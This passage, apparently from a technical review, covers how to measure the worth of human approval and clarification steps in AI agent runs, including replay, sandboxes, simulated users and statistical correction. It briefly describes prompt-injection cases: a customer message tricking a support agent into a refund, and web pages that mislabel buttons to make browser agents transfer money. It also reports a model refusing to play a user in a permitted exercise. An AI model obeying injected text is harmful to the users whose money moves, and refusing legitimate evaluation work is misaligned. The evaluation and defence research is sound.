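Branching can also help decide where a checkpoint should go. At each step of a failed run, the method in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) keeps everything before that step fixed, lets the agent decide again and continues the run many times. An early step can appear to matter even when it is irrelevant, because restarting there also gives the agent another chance at the decisive step later. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment.

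In Shah's example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a full refund. The agent decides on the refund one step before issuing it, and from this point of commitment it would almost always go ahead if left alone. A supervisor can still refuse the refund, so an approval step just before the payment keeps its value. A clarification step would have to come before the agent decides. Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models of a run in which the right answer was known beforehand.

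*Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from a point partway through a run with its chance of failing from the start, using 120 tasks that involve calendars, refunds, email and inventories. If the agent nearly always fails from the start, the task is probably too hard for it, and correcting the work halfway through may not help much if the same agent then continues. If the chance of failure jumps partway through, a checkpoint just before the jump could help more.

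### What the evaluator has to save

If programs are still running, an evaluator has to restore both the run's files and the programs' memory to the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when only one of them is restored. If the evaluator restores only the files, a running program's memory still holds contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the memory leaves the program working on files that have changed since that moment.

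A sandbox is forkable if several continuations can start from one saved state. DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed since the last save, takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state and usually 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. In the same tests, E2B, an existing sandbox that copies whole virtual machines, took about 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.4 seconds to restore it. Either is fast enough for an evaluator who saves one state per human decision, so how completely a sandbox saves the state matters more than how fast. For example, DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task's own folder, so changes that one continuation makes there could still be present when the next one starts.

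The speed matters more in training, where an agent may branch tens of thousands of times. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent by restoring the state at up to four steps in each run, making the agent try a different action, and subtracting the new result from the original one. After the same training time on the same hardware, their agent solved 41.7% of the test tasks, compared with 36.7% for one trained on final results alone. Each comparison used only one new continuation, which is far too few to judge a single decision, but averaging over thousands of comparisons can work.

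Li and colleagues had to remove tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. They ran the known correct solution to each task three times and dropped the task if the results differed, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. Some tests depended, for example, on the time zone or on the order in which a program listed its data. Three runs can easily miss an unreliable test, since one that fails at random one time in ten has a 73% chance of giving the same result all three times.

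Databases need the same care as files. In a test environment called AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the version in memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

The clock is also part of the state. Suppose a shop accepts refund requests until the end of September, and the evaluator runs one arm on 30 September and the other on 1 October. The agent may correctly refuse the refund in the second arm because the deadline has passed, which has nothing to do with the reviewer. Canale and Soulis avoided this by telling their agents that it was always 1 September 2026.

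Random numbers are the easiest part to overlook. A program usually takes them from a long sequence fixed by a starting number called the seed. A restored program needs both the seed and its position in that sequence to continue as the original run would have.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested what happens when the position isn't saved. They saved runs at 24 points in an environment whose tools failed at random, in either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script made every move after the restart, so no language model added randomness. The restored states had the same hash as the saved ones (a hash is a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes), but the continuations diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The hash didn't detect the difference because the position wasn't among the saved data. When they saved and restored the position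 as well, none of the 24 states diverged.

Comparing restored copies with each other would not have caught the error, because they had all started from the same wrong position. For each of the 24 states, the five copies, all started with the same seed, agreed with one another. To catch the error, an evaluator has to compare a restored continuation with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded step.

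### Exact replay and equal chances

The divergence didn't change any final results, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. Whether it would change the measured worth of a checkpoint is unknown and depends partly on what the evaluator wants to find out.

Exact replay means that a restored run takes the same steps as the live run whenever it gets the same random numbers. Equality of distributions is a weaker condition, which requires only that each possible ending be as likely in the restored run as it would have been in the live run. The restored run may still go differently each time, just as two fair dice have the same odds but can land on different numbers.

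An evaluator who wants to know why one run failed needs either exact replay or many continuations. To estimate a checkpoint's average worth, the evaluator only needs continuations from the snapshot to have the same distribution of outcomes as continuations from the original state. A snapshot that restores the random number generator to the wrong position may be harmless for this estimate, as long as the new position is no more likely to produce good results than the old one.

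If every continuation starts from the same position in the random number sequence, the tools fail at the same moments each time, and five continuations provide less information than they appear to. The evaluator should give each continuation within an arm its own random numbers. Sharing those numbers between the arms can make the comparison more precise.

To check for equal distributions, the evaluator can compare the success rates of continuations from the restored state and from a state rebuilt step by step, keeping the agent's original action in both groups. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. They also point out that the comparison between the two arms is fair if both start from the same restored state, even if that state differs a little from the original run. The result then holds for the restored state, and the check shows whether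 it also holds for the run that the reviewer saw.

### Where branching breaks down

Hosted models make exact replay difficult. Shah says their answers can vary even at temperature zero, because the provider processes many users' requests together and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, none of four comparable answers matched, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled. Shah suggests reporting how often a replayed model chooses the same action as before, but gives no figure.

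An evaluator can still measure averages with a hosted model by running enough continuations. The larger risk is that the provider changes the model during the experiment. If all the placebo continuations run in the first week and the others in the second, an update could look like the reviewer's effect. Alternating between the two kinds of continuation avoids this.

No sandbox can restore a live outside service. If the first continuation pays a real refund, the payment provider may reject the second continuation's refund as a duplicate. Dong and colleagues list workarounds, such as holding outgoing actions until the end or reversing them afterwards. A company can reverse a payment, but the customer will still have read the email about it. The usual solution is a simulated service, and both Shah and Canale and Soulis worked only with simulated tools.

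A simulation introduces its own errors. If an evaluator of the invented desk C left the payment provider's overnight check for duplicates out of the simulation, the supervisor would appear to prevent a loss of €6,000 a month when the supervisor actually prevents none.

Recorded responses are another substitute. Li and colleagues recorded outside websites' responses and played them back during training, but they had to exclude any task in which the agent sent a request that wasn't in the recording. In a test of a checkpoint, that rule would remove many of the runs the evaluator most needs, which are those where the reviewer's decision led the agent to do something new.

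The evaluator cannot reset the other people in the task either. A supplier who has already answered the agent's email will be puzzled to receive it again, and may answer differently. The evaluator can reuse the recorded answer as long as the agent asks the same question in both runs, but if the questions differ, someone has to play the supplier and write a new answer.

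## Choosing who plays the human

The evaluator also needs someone or something to play the person at the checkpoint. That could be a scripted oracle, which looks up the correct decision or answer, or a language model instructed to act as the user. The evaluator could also replay decisions that people made in earlier runs, or ask people to make new ones.

| Who plays the human | Main cost | Can the evaluator repeat it? | Likely error in the checkpoint's worth |
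|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted oracle | Working out the right answers beforehand | Exactly | Too high, because it never misreads or tires |
| Language model | Model calls at every stop | Roughly, until the provider changes the model | Often too high, but it can go either way |
| Recorded decisions | Finding and preparing usable recordings | Exactly, while the agent stays on the recorded path | Small at the recorded stop, probably too low afterwards |
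| Recruited or real users | Wages and waiting | Only with new people, or with people who remember the task | Either way for recruits, who may be more careful than real users but have nothing of their own at stake |

These errors matter more than they would in an ordinary benchmark. When two agents are tested with the same simulated user, some of the simulator's flaws affect both and cancel out. In a checkpoint experiment, the human often takes part in only one arm. If a simulated supervisor then raises the success rate by 9 points more than a real one would, the experiment overstates the checkpoint's value by 9 points.

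### What a perfect reviewer could achieve

At the invented refund desk B, an oracle would refuse all 40 duplicates and nothing else, saving €7,500 a month after the cost of reading, compared with the supervisor's €5,500. At desk C, where the payment provider reverses duplicates anyway, even an oracle would lose €500 a month, so the company could drop that checkpoint without testing anyone.

A high ceiling proves much less, since real reviewers may come nowhere near it. It also covers only what the oracle can do. An oracle that silently picks the right button would miss the benefit of asking the agent for its reasons, which helped in the experiment by Lee and colleagues although the user never refused anything. (A script that approves at random, like the one in the robot experiment, only tests the gate.)

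An oracle is sometimes good enough for the final result, because the question is about the screen, not the person reading it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studies browser agents whose approval prompts repeat text from the web page. A malicious page can label a button "Save draft" when it actually transfers money to a criminal. The paper's card instead shows the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, in a part of the browser that the page can't change.

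They tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. The results pool 293 trials with five AI models, three of which tried only some of the tasks.

| Arm | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt that repeats the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
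| Card, but page text not marked as untrusted for the agent | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

A script played the human throughout. With the ordinary prompt, it refused an action if the description named something alarming that the task didn't require, such as deleting an account. With the card, it refused every action the card marked as an elevated risk, for example because the user had never mentioned the recipient.

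The result for the ordinary prompt is convincing even without human participants. If the screen says only "Save draft", even a very careful reader can't tell that the button will transfer €5,000. The 0% for the card needs more caution, because the script obeyed every warning and a program that refused those actions by itself would have scored the same. In one attack, the page changed the recipient after the approval, and the software stopped the payment without asking anyone.

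Irshad and colleagues claim only that the card shows the true action and its risk, and they say a distracted user would weaken every arm. The scripted human's rules for refusing differed between the two arms, although they describe the evidence on the screen as the only difference, so some of the 72-point gap may come from the rules. Measuring the card's catch rate would require human participants, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's trial approved a planted dangerous command.

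### What simulated users get wrong

A language model can answer unscripted questions, so it is the obvious substitute for a person in longer tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests and succeeds if it makes the right changes to a database and gives the customer the right information. The agent was always GPT-4o, but four different models played the customer in 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may play a customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

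They then gave 18 of the tasks to people, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% in the simulation. The errors were much larger at some difficulty levels, and they went in both directions. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

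Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to score the simulation. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level has only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also looked at who caused the failures in 45 conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the person caused 62.2%. A simulation can therefore hide cases in which a person's answer at the checkpoint makes the outcome worse.

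Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with all four models trained specially to imitate people than with actual people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions.

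The simulators were more cooperative than people and varied less. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29%. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Simulators also tended to give more of their information at the start.

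For a clarification step, these habits bias the measurement in opposite directions. A simulated user who explains everything at the start leaves the agent nothing to ask, so the step looks useless. One who answers each question fully and correctly makes the step look better than it is. An approval step probably also looks better than it is, because model supervisors, such as those in ReplayRCA, read every prompt and don't lose attention through boredom as people can.

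These simulators are hard to fix with better instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points. Most of these simulators are now old, but outside OpenAI's GPT family, more capable models didn't reliably behave more like people.

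A model may also refuse to play the human. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus refused to play the user in a persuasion exercise, and the software recorded the agents' scores as zero. An evaluator who didn't read the transcripts would blame the agents for those scores.

The usual checks of a simulator's quality can miss a fault that would ruin a test of an approval step. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulated user in ten ways, such as by telling it to approve broken work. Sets of quality measures from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were higher for the users who approved broken work than for the undamaged ones. The paper's new measures detected all ten, but those that measure group behaviour did no better than chance when only a tenth to a half of the simulated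 users approved broken work.

### Recorded decisions fit the run they came from

An evaluator who branches a run can safely replay a recorded decision at the stop where the person made it, because the agent is in the state the person saw. If the agent then does something new, the person's later messages may no longer fit. For example, a message telling the agent to undo a premature change makes no sense if the agent hasn't made that change.

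Usable recordings are also scarce. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and turned 109 of them, or 0.97%, into repeatable tasks. The selection was deliberately strict and excluded sessions that mainly depended on deployments, private credentials or live services, which are the sessions where an approval step can prevent the most damage.

To avoid mistimed replies, Wu and colleagues gave a language model the user's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with new agents and found that this simulator often had no suitable message to send. In 96.1% of replays, it at least once just accepted the agent's work or told the agent to carry on, and a reviewer that does this makes a checkpoint look worthless.

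Kim and colleagues' simulator works from what the user wanted and why they accepted or rejected the agent's work. It replied passively in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for extra work that the real user never requested.

Their test of whether a simulator adapts is also useful for checkpoints. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them, then scored how much of the work each finished and how many messages it needed. With their simulator, the agent that avoided those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together's simulator, it won 55.6%, which could be chance. If results with a simulated reviewer don't distinguish these two agents, they are unlikely to show what a real reviewer adds.

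Recordings also contain few rare events, as Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation*, and may not include any destructive commands. If developers label each recorded conversation by how it ended and train a simulator on those labels, the simulated user's early messages may reflect an ending that a real user couldn't have foreseen.

### Where people are still necessary

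Studies with real people are slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues needed 451 participants to get three conversations per task with a single agent. Comparing four checkpoint designs in the same way, with new participants for each, would take about 1,800 people.

Recruits are also acting a role, and nobody loses money if they approve the wrong refund. Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only the conversations that an AI judge rated as careful enough. That filter is reasonable for comparing simulators, but in a test of an approval step it could remove the careless clicks that the evaluator wants to measure. Real users care about the result, but an evaluator can't plant a disastrous error in their work, or reset the work and repeat the test.

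Results also vary with who takes part. Among the American participants in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first.

### Correcting the simulator with a few people

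An evaluator can save money by combining these methods. The evaluator first uses the oracle to estimate the most each design could be worth, and drops any design that costs more than that. A simulator is then used to compare the remaining designs, such as three versions of an approval screen. Finally, people test the most promising design on a random subsample of the cases, and the evaluator uses their results to correct the simulator's estimate.

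The option that does best in simulation is only a candidate at that stage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but, depending on the model, also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

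This example uses invented numbers to show the correction. An evaluator has saved 400 runs, each at the moment when an agent proposes a refund. A simulated supervisor decides on all 400, and the evaluator branches each run to measure what the decision was worth. The decisions are worth an average of €12 per proposed refund. The evaluator then draws 50 of the 400 runs at random and asks recruited supervisors to decide on those too.

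| Average worth per refund (invented) | Simulated supervisor | Human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 refunds | €12 | not measured |
| Random 50 | €13 | €8 |

On the 50 refunds that both judged, the simulator was €5 too high. The corrected estimate for all 400 is therefore

12 − (13 − 8) = €7.

This is €1 less than the human average. The simulator did slightly better on the random 50 than on the full 400, so people would probably have done a little worse on the full set too.

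How far to trust that last adjustment depends on how well the simulator tracks people from one refund to the next. A more general version of the formula, from a method called prediction-powered inference, includes a weight λ:

corrected worth = 8 − λ × (13 − 12).

With λ = 1 the answer is again €7, and with λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the simulator and reports €8. The method sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

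The gain in precision is usually small. In the applications that Hullman and colleagues review, simulated answers added at most about 14% to the effective number of human ones. At that rate, the 50 human decisions would give an estimate as precise as about 57 would alone. If 50 are far too few to settle the question, adding 400 simulated decisions won't be enough. Simulation saves most by letting the evaluator rule out designs before testing them on people.

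The €5 gap is also uncertain. If it varied between refunds with a standard deviation of €30, its 95% interval would run from about −€3 to €13. And the correction only estimates what these supervisors would have achieved, so if they were fresher than the company's own staff, the €7 is still too high.

The evaluator must draw the 50 decisions at random, because a hand-picked set of clear cases would give the wrong gap. The evaluator also mustn't use those cases to tune the simulator. Each new screen design needs its own correction, since people may skim a longer screen that a model reads in full. If the simulator errs in opposite directions on easy and hard cases, as in *Lost in Simulation*, the €5 holds only for this mix of refunds. A company that expects a different mix needs a separate gap for each level of difficulty, and 50 decisions will rarely be enough to estimate them all.

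## Measuring a clarification step by withholding information

A clarification step can only help when the agent lacks something it needs to know. To create that situation, evaluators take a complete task, remove some of the information and run the agent under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent gets the complete task and can't ask questions. In the withheld condition, it gets the shortened task and still can't ask questions. In the ask condition, it gets the shortened task and can question someone who has the complete version.

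The ask result minus the withheld result is the success that the step adds, before the cost of the interruptions. Dividing it by the total loss from the missing information gives the recovered share:

recovered share = (ask − withheld) / (full − withheld).

For example, in *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested a coding agent on 250 software issues. The agent solved 41.6% of them with the complete description and 22.4% with a shortened one. When a small model called Clariti first asked a simulated user about the gaps, the agent solved 36.8%. The recovered share is

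(36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4) = 14.4 / 19.2 = 75%.

The paper's own figure is 88%, which is 36.8 divided by 41.6. On that scale, an agent that asks nothing would score 54%, because it can solve many of the shortened issues anyway.

The recovered share can also mislead when the loss is small. If an agent solved 24% of the complete tasks and 22% of the shortened ones, a gain of one percentage point would count as recovering half the loss. The evaluator should therefore also report the difference of 14.4 points, which is used to calculate the checkpoint's net value.

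### What an answer is worth

The theory behind this design is the value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. If a is an action, y an answer and U a number for how good the outcome is, then

value of information = E[maxₐ E(U | a, y)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is the expected outcome if the agent hears the answer and then picks the best action, averaged over the answers it might hear. The second is the expected outcome of the best action without the answer. If no possible answer would change the action, the two terms are equal and the answer has no value.

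Suppose the agent that has to send a signed contract doesn't know which of two people should receive it. In this invented example, its best guess is right 70% of the time, and sending the contract to the wrong person costs €100. Guessing therefore costs €30 on average, so a reliable answer is worth €30. If the interruption costs €2, the agent should ask.

Suppose instead that the guess is right 95% of the time, but the busy manager names the wrong person in one answer out of ten. Guessing then loses €5 on average. Even when the manager contradicts the guess, the guess is still 68% likely to be right, so an ideal agent would ignore the answer, making it worth nothing. An agent that always obeys the manager loses €10 on average, so asking makes it €5 worse off, not counting the interruption.

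In Howard's theory, information never has negative value before costs, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore it. Real agents can misuse an answer, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define a question's worth by what one particular agent does with the reply. They branch a conversation, make the agent ask about a chosen item in some continuations, let it carry on in others, and compare the average results. The agent may still ask its own questions when it carries on, so the difference is what the chosen question adds.

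Their example is an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking about a deadline could settle the choice. They also point out that a question's value changes as training improves the agent's guesses or its use of answers. A figure measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

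### Software issues with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran the three conditions on 500 software issues from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue to a summary without the important details, and also played the user who knew them. The table shows the results for five of the six models. The success rates for Sonnet 4, DeepSeek and Llama come from the paper's breakdown of issues by whether the agent learned which files to change. (Elsewhere the paper gives 41.8% for Sonnet 4, which doesn't fit that breakdown.)

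| Agent's model | Solved in the ask condition | Ask divided by full | Implied full result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27% | 80% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 9% |

Every model solved significantly more issues when it asked than when it couldn't, but significantly fewer than when it had the full issue. The paper's first version, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, reports that asking raised Haiku's success rate by 74% over the withheld condition. This implies that Haiku solved about 15% of issues in the withheld condition and that its recovered share was about 63%, well below the 80% in the table.

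Agents in the ask condition had to ask questions, because without an explicit instruction they almost never did. The results therefore show what answers are worth to an agent that is forced to ask for them. The agents also learned from the instruction that the user was holding back useful details, which agents in the withheld condition didn't know. A placebo arm, in which the user answers every question with "I don't have that information", would separate the effect of this hint from the effect of the answers.

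The simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, information the full condition didn't include. So the ask condition could in principle have beaten the full one, and the recovered share may be somewhat too high. Sonnet 4's withheld result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 100 of the 500 issues.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) updated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent solved 54.8% of the shortened issues without asking and 70.4% of the complete ones. A single agent that could ask solved 61.2% of the shortened issues, recovering 41% of the loss. When a second agent watched for missing information while the first wrote the code, they solved 69.4%, recovering 94%. Both setups used the same model, so most of the improvement came from noticing the gaps and asking about them.

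An agent that asks more readily may also ask when nothing is missing. To count these needless questions, an evaluator needs a fourth condition in which the agent has full information and is allowed to ask. Ambig-SWE includes a separate test of this kind, in which the models could choose whether to ask. Under the most insistent of three instructions, Sonnet 4 asked questions on only 3% of the complete issues and failed to ask on 18% of the shortened ones. Llama asked questions on 93% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, the sixth model, never asked any.

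### Estimating the gain without answering

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated what clarification could add without having anyone answer clarifying questions. It used seven versions of each of 48 office and computing tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Each version was run three times with each of 20 pairs of a model and a harness (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of its rules, including any missing from the version it was given.

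If an agent asked for clarification, it got no reply. Afterwards, the researchers replaced the outcome of each run that had asked:

estimated outcome = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is the average of this outcome minus the average of J.

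Suppose an agent asks for clarification in four of ten runs and fails all four, and succeeds in two of the other six. Its observed success rate is 20%. If it succeeds in 75% of its full-information runs, each of the four failed runs counts as 0.75 of a success. The total rises from two successes to five, so the estimated gain is 30 percentage points.

Average success with complete information was 76.5%. The table gives the results for the other versions, with the recovered share calculated from them.

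| What the task lacked | Observed success | Estimated success | Gain in points | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 6.6 | 13% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 24.1 | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 6.6 | 14% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 9.6 | 17% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 3.1 | 7% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 4% |

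The gain averages about 15 points for unclear goals and about 3 for unclear constraints. The estimate avoids the bias that simulated users introduce, because nobody plays the user, but it assumes that the answer is perfect and that the agent uses it perfectly. F comes from runs in which the agent knew everything from the start, so the estimate treats a reply about one missing fact as if it supplied all of them. It also assumes that the agent loses no time and hasn't already done anything it would need to undo. In the invented example, if answers added only half as many successes, the gain would be 15 points instead of 30.

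Ambig-SWE suggests that these assumptions are too generous, since its agents did worse after asking than with the full issue. The lack of replies probably inflates the gain too, because an agent that stops to wait leaves the task unfinished, whereas one that knew nobody was available might have guessed correctly. The 15 points should therefore be read as an upper limit on the gain from the questions these agents actually asked, though a product that made them ask more often could gain more.

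The gain for constraints is small for a different reason. No run succeeded without the missing constraint, so the whole 3.2-point gain comes from runs that asked for it. If those runs succeeded at the average full-information rate, only about 4% of runs asked. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete information, and evidently didn't notice that anything was missing. An answer about a constraint may be very valuable, but a clarification step can't provide it unless the agent sees a reason to ask.

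The task design also contributed to the 0%. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbade the agent from opening certain protected files. The other version left out this rule and told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that followed this instruction could easily break the hidden rule.

How often agents asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An evaluator who tests a model in one harness can't assume that the clarification step will be worth as much in another.

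### Good questions don't guarantee good results

Scoring an agent's questions is easier than working out what they changed. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure called Ask-F1. The benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five blockers, which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. Many appear only once the agent has started work. The agent can send questions to a tool, which returns the missing fact if the question is about a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

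Precision is the share of questions that are about a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

In the results below, a model solved a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

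| Model | Ask-F1, database | Solved, database | Ask-F1, software | Solved, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 39.3% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 17.3% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.3% | 5.3% | 33.2% | 2.0% |

On the database tasks, the models that asked better questions also solved more tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most. Opus solved only about 14 software tasks and Gemini about 8, so their order could be due to chance.

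Irrelevant questions lower Ask-F1 even if they don't harm the task. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks two good questions and guesses the rest has an Ask-F1 of 57% and will almost certainly fail. An agent that resolves all five with 50 questions has an Ask-F1 of 18% and can succeed, though few users would tolerate that many questions. Ask-F1 weighs the benefit of answers against the burden of questions in a fixed way, regardless of how disruptive an interruption is in a particular product. An evaluator who wants the net value should measure success and the number of questions separately, then assign a value to each.

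Average recall also doesn't show how the resolved blockers are spread over the tasks. An agent that resolves every blocker in a third of the tasks and none in the others can solve that third, while one that resolves a third of the blockers in every task has the same recall and solves nothing. Even an agent that gets all the answers can fail, because it still has to write working code.

Trinh and colleagues have some evidence for their argument that asking and solving are closely linked. When they trained a smaller model with rewards for asking relevant questions and resolving blockers, both its Ask-F1 and its success on new tasks improved. Ask-F1 may therefore be a useful training signal, even though it can't replace a measure of what a clarification step is worth.

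They also kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. This makes the result with information withheld close to zero by design, so the recovered share is roughly the result with asking divided by the result with full information. For Claude Opus 4.6, that share is 43% on the database tasks and 14% on the software tasks. In ordinary work, many requests have no gaps or have gaps that an agent can fill by itself, so a clarification step would add less.

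*LHAW* (2026) describes a less restrictive way to choose tasks. The researchers remove information from a task, run agents on the shortened version, and classify the gap by the agents' results. A gap is outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail, divergent if their results vary, and benign if the missing information makes no difference. An evaluator could keep all three kinds and weight them by how often they occur in real requests.

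### When clarification makes results worse

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested clarification on 189 tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check specifications and proofs. Each task was to turn a description of a program into a formal statement of which inputs the program accepts (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). In the ask condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer who had the reference solution, and then rewrote the description. One of four models then turned the description into Lean.

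| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. The strongest, GPT-5.6's gain of 6.3 points, has a 95% interval from 0.0 to 12.7. But the success rate fell in three of the eight comparisons, even though the developer knew the right answers.

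With Sonnet 4.6 writing the Lean and up to ten questions allowed, 26 tasks that had failed now succeeded and 34 that had succeeded now failed. Much of the damage came before the content was checked, because the number of specifications that were valid Lean fell from 162 to 145. The share of valid specifications that were also correct rose from 70% to 73%. The answers may have given the model a better idea of what to write but made it harder to express in valid Lean. However, the two percentages cover different sets of tasks, so the rise could also come from which specifications happened to be valid. The largest losses were in the postconditions.

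Allaham and colleagues ran a new dialogue for each of the four models, so the table doesn't rank how well the models use the same answers, even though Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and played the developer in every dialogue. GPT-5.6 may have gained more than Sonnet 4.6 because it uses answers better or because it happened to receive better dialogues. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend saving the dialogues and giving the same ones to every model. An evaluator who does this can then rerun the dialogues separately to see how much they vary.

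They also generated only one specification per task in each condition, so some of the 60 changes are probably random, and the intervals don't account for that randomness.

The ask condition changed the available information, but it also made the description longer and put it in a different model's words. A placebo arm, in which Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the description without real answers, would show how much the rewriting matters.

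### Which missing facts count

An evaluator who removes all the information at once can't tell which answers were worth an interruption. *Asking What Matters* sorts the information in software issues into six categories and removes one to three of them at a time. On 700 issues shortened this way, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success from which categories were available, and used Shapley values to measure how much each category affected the prediction.

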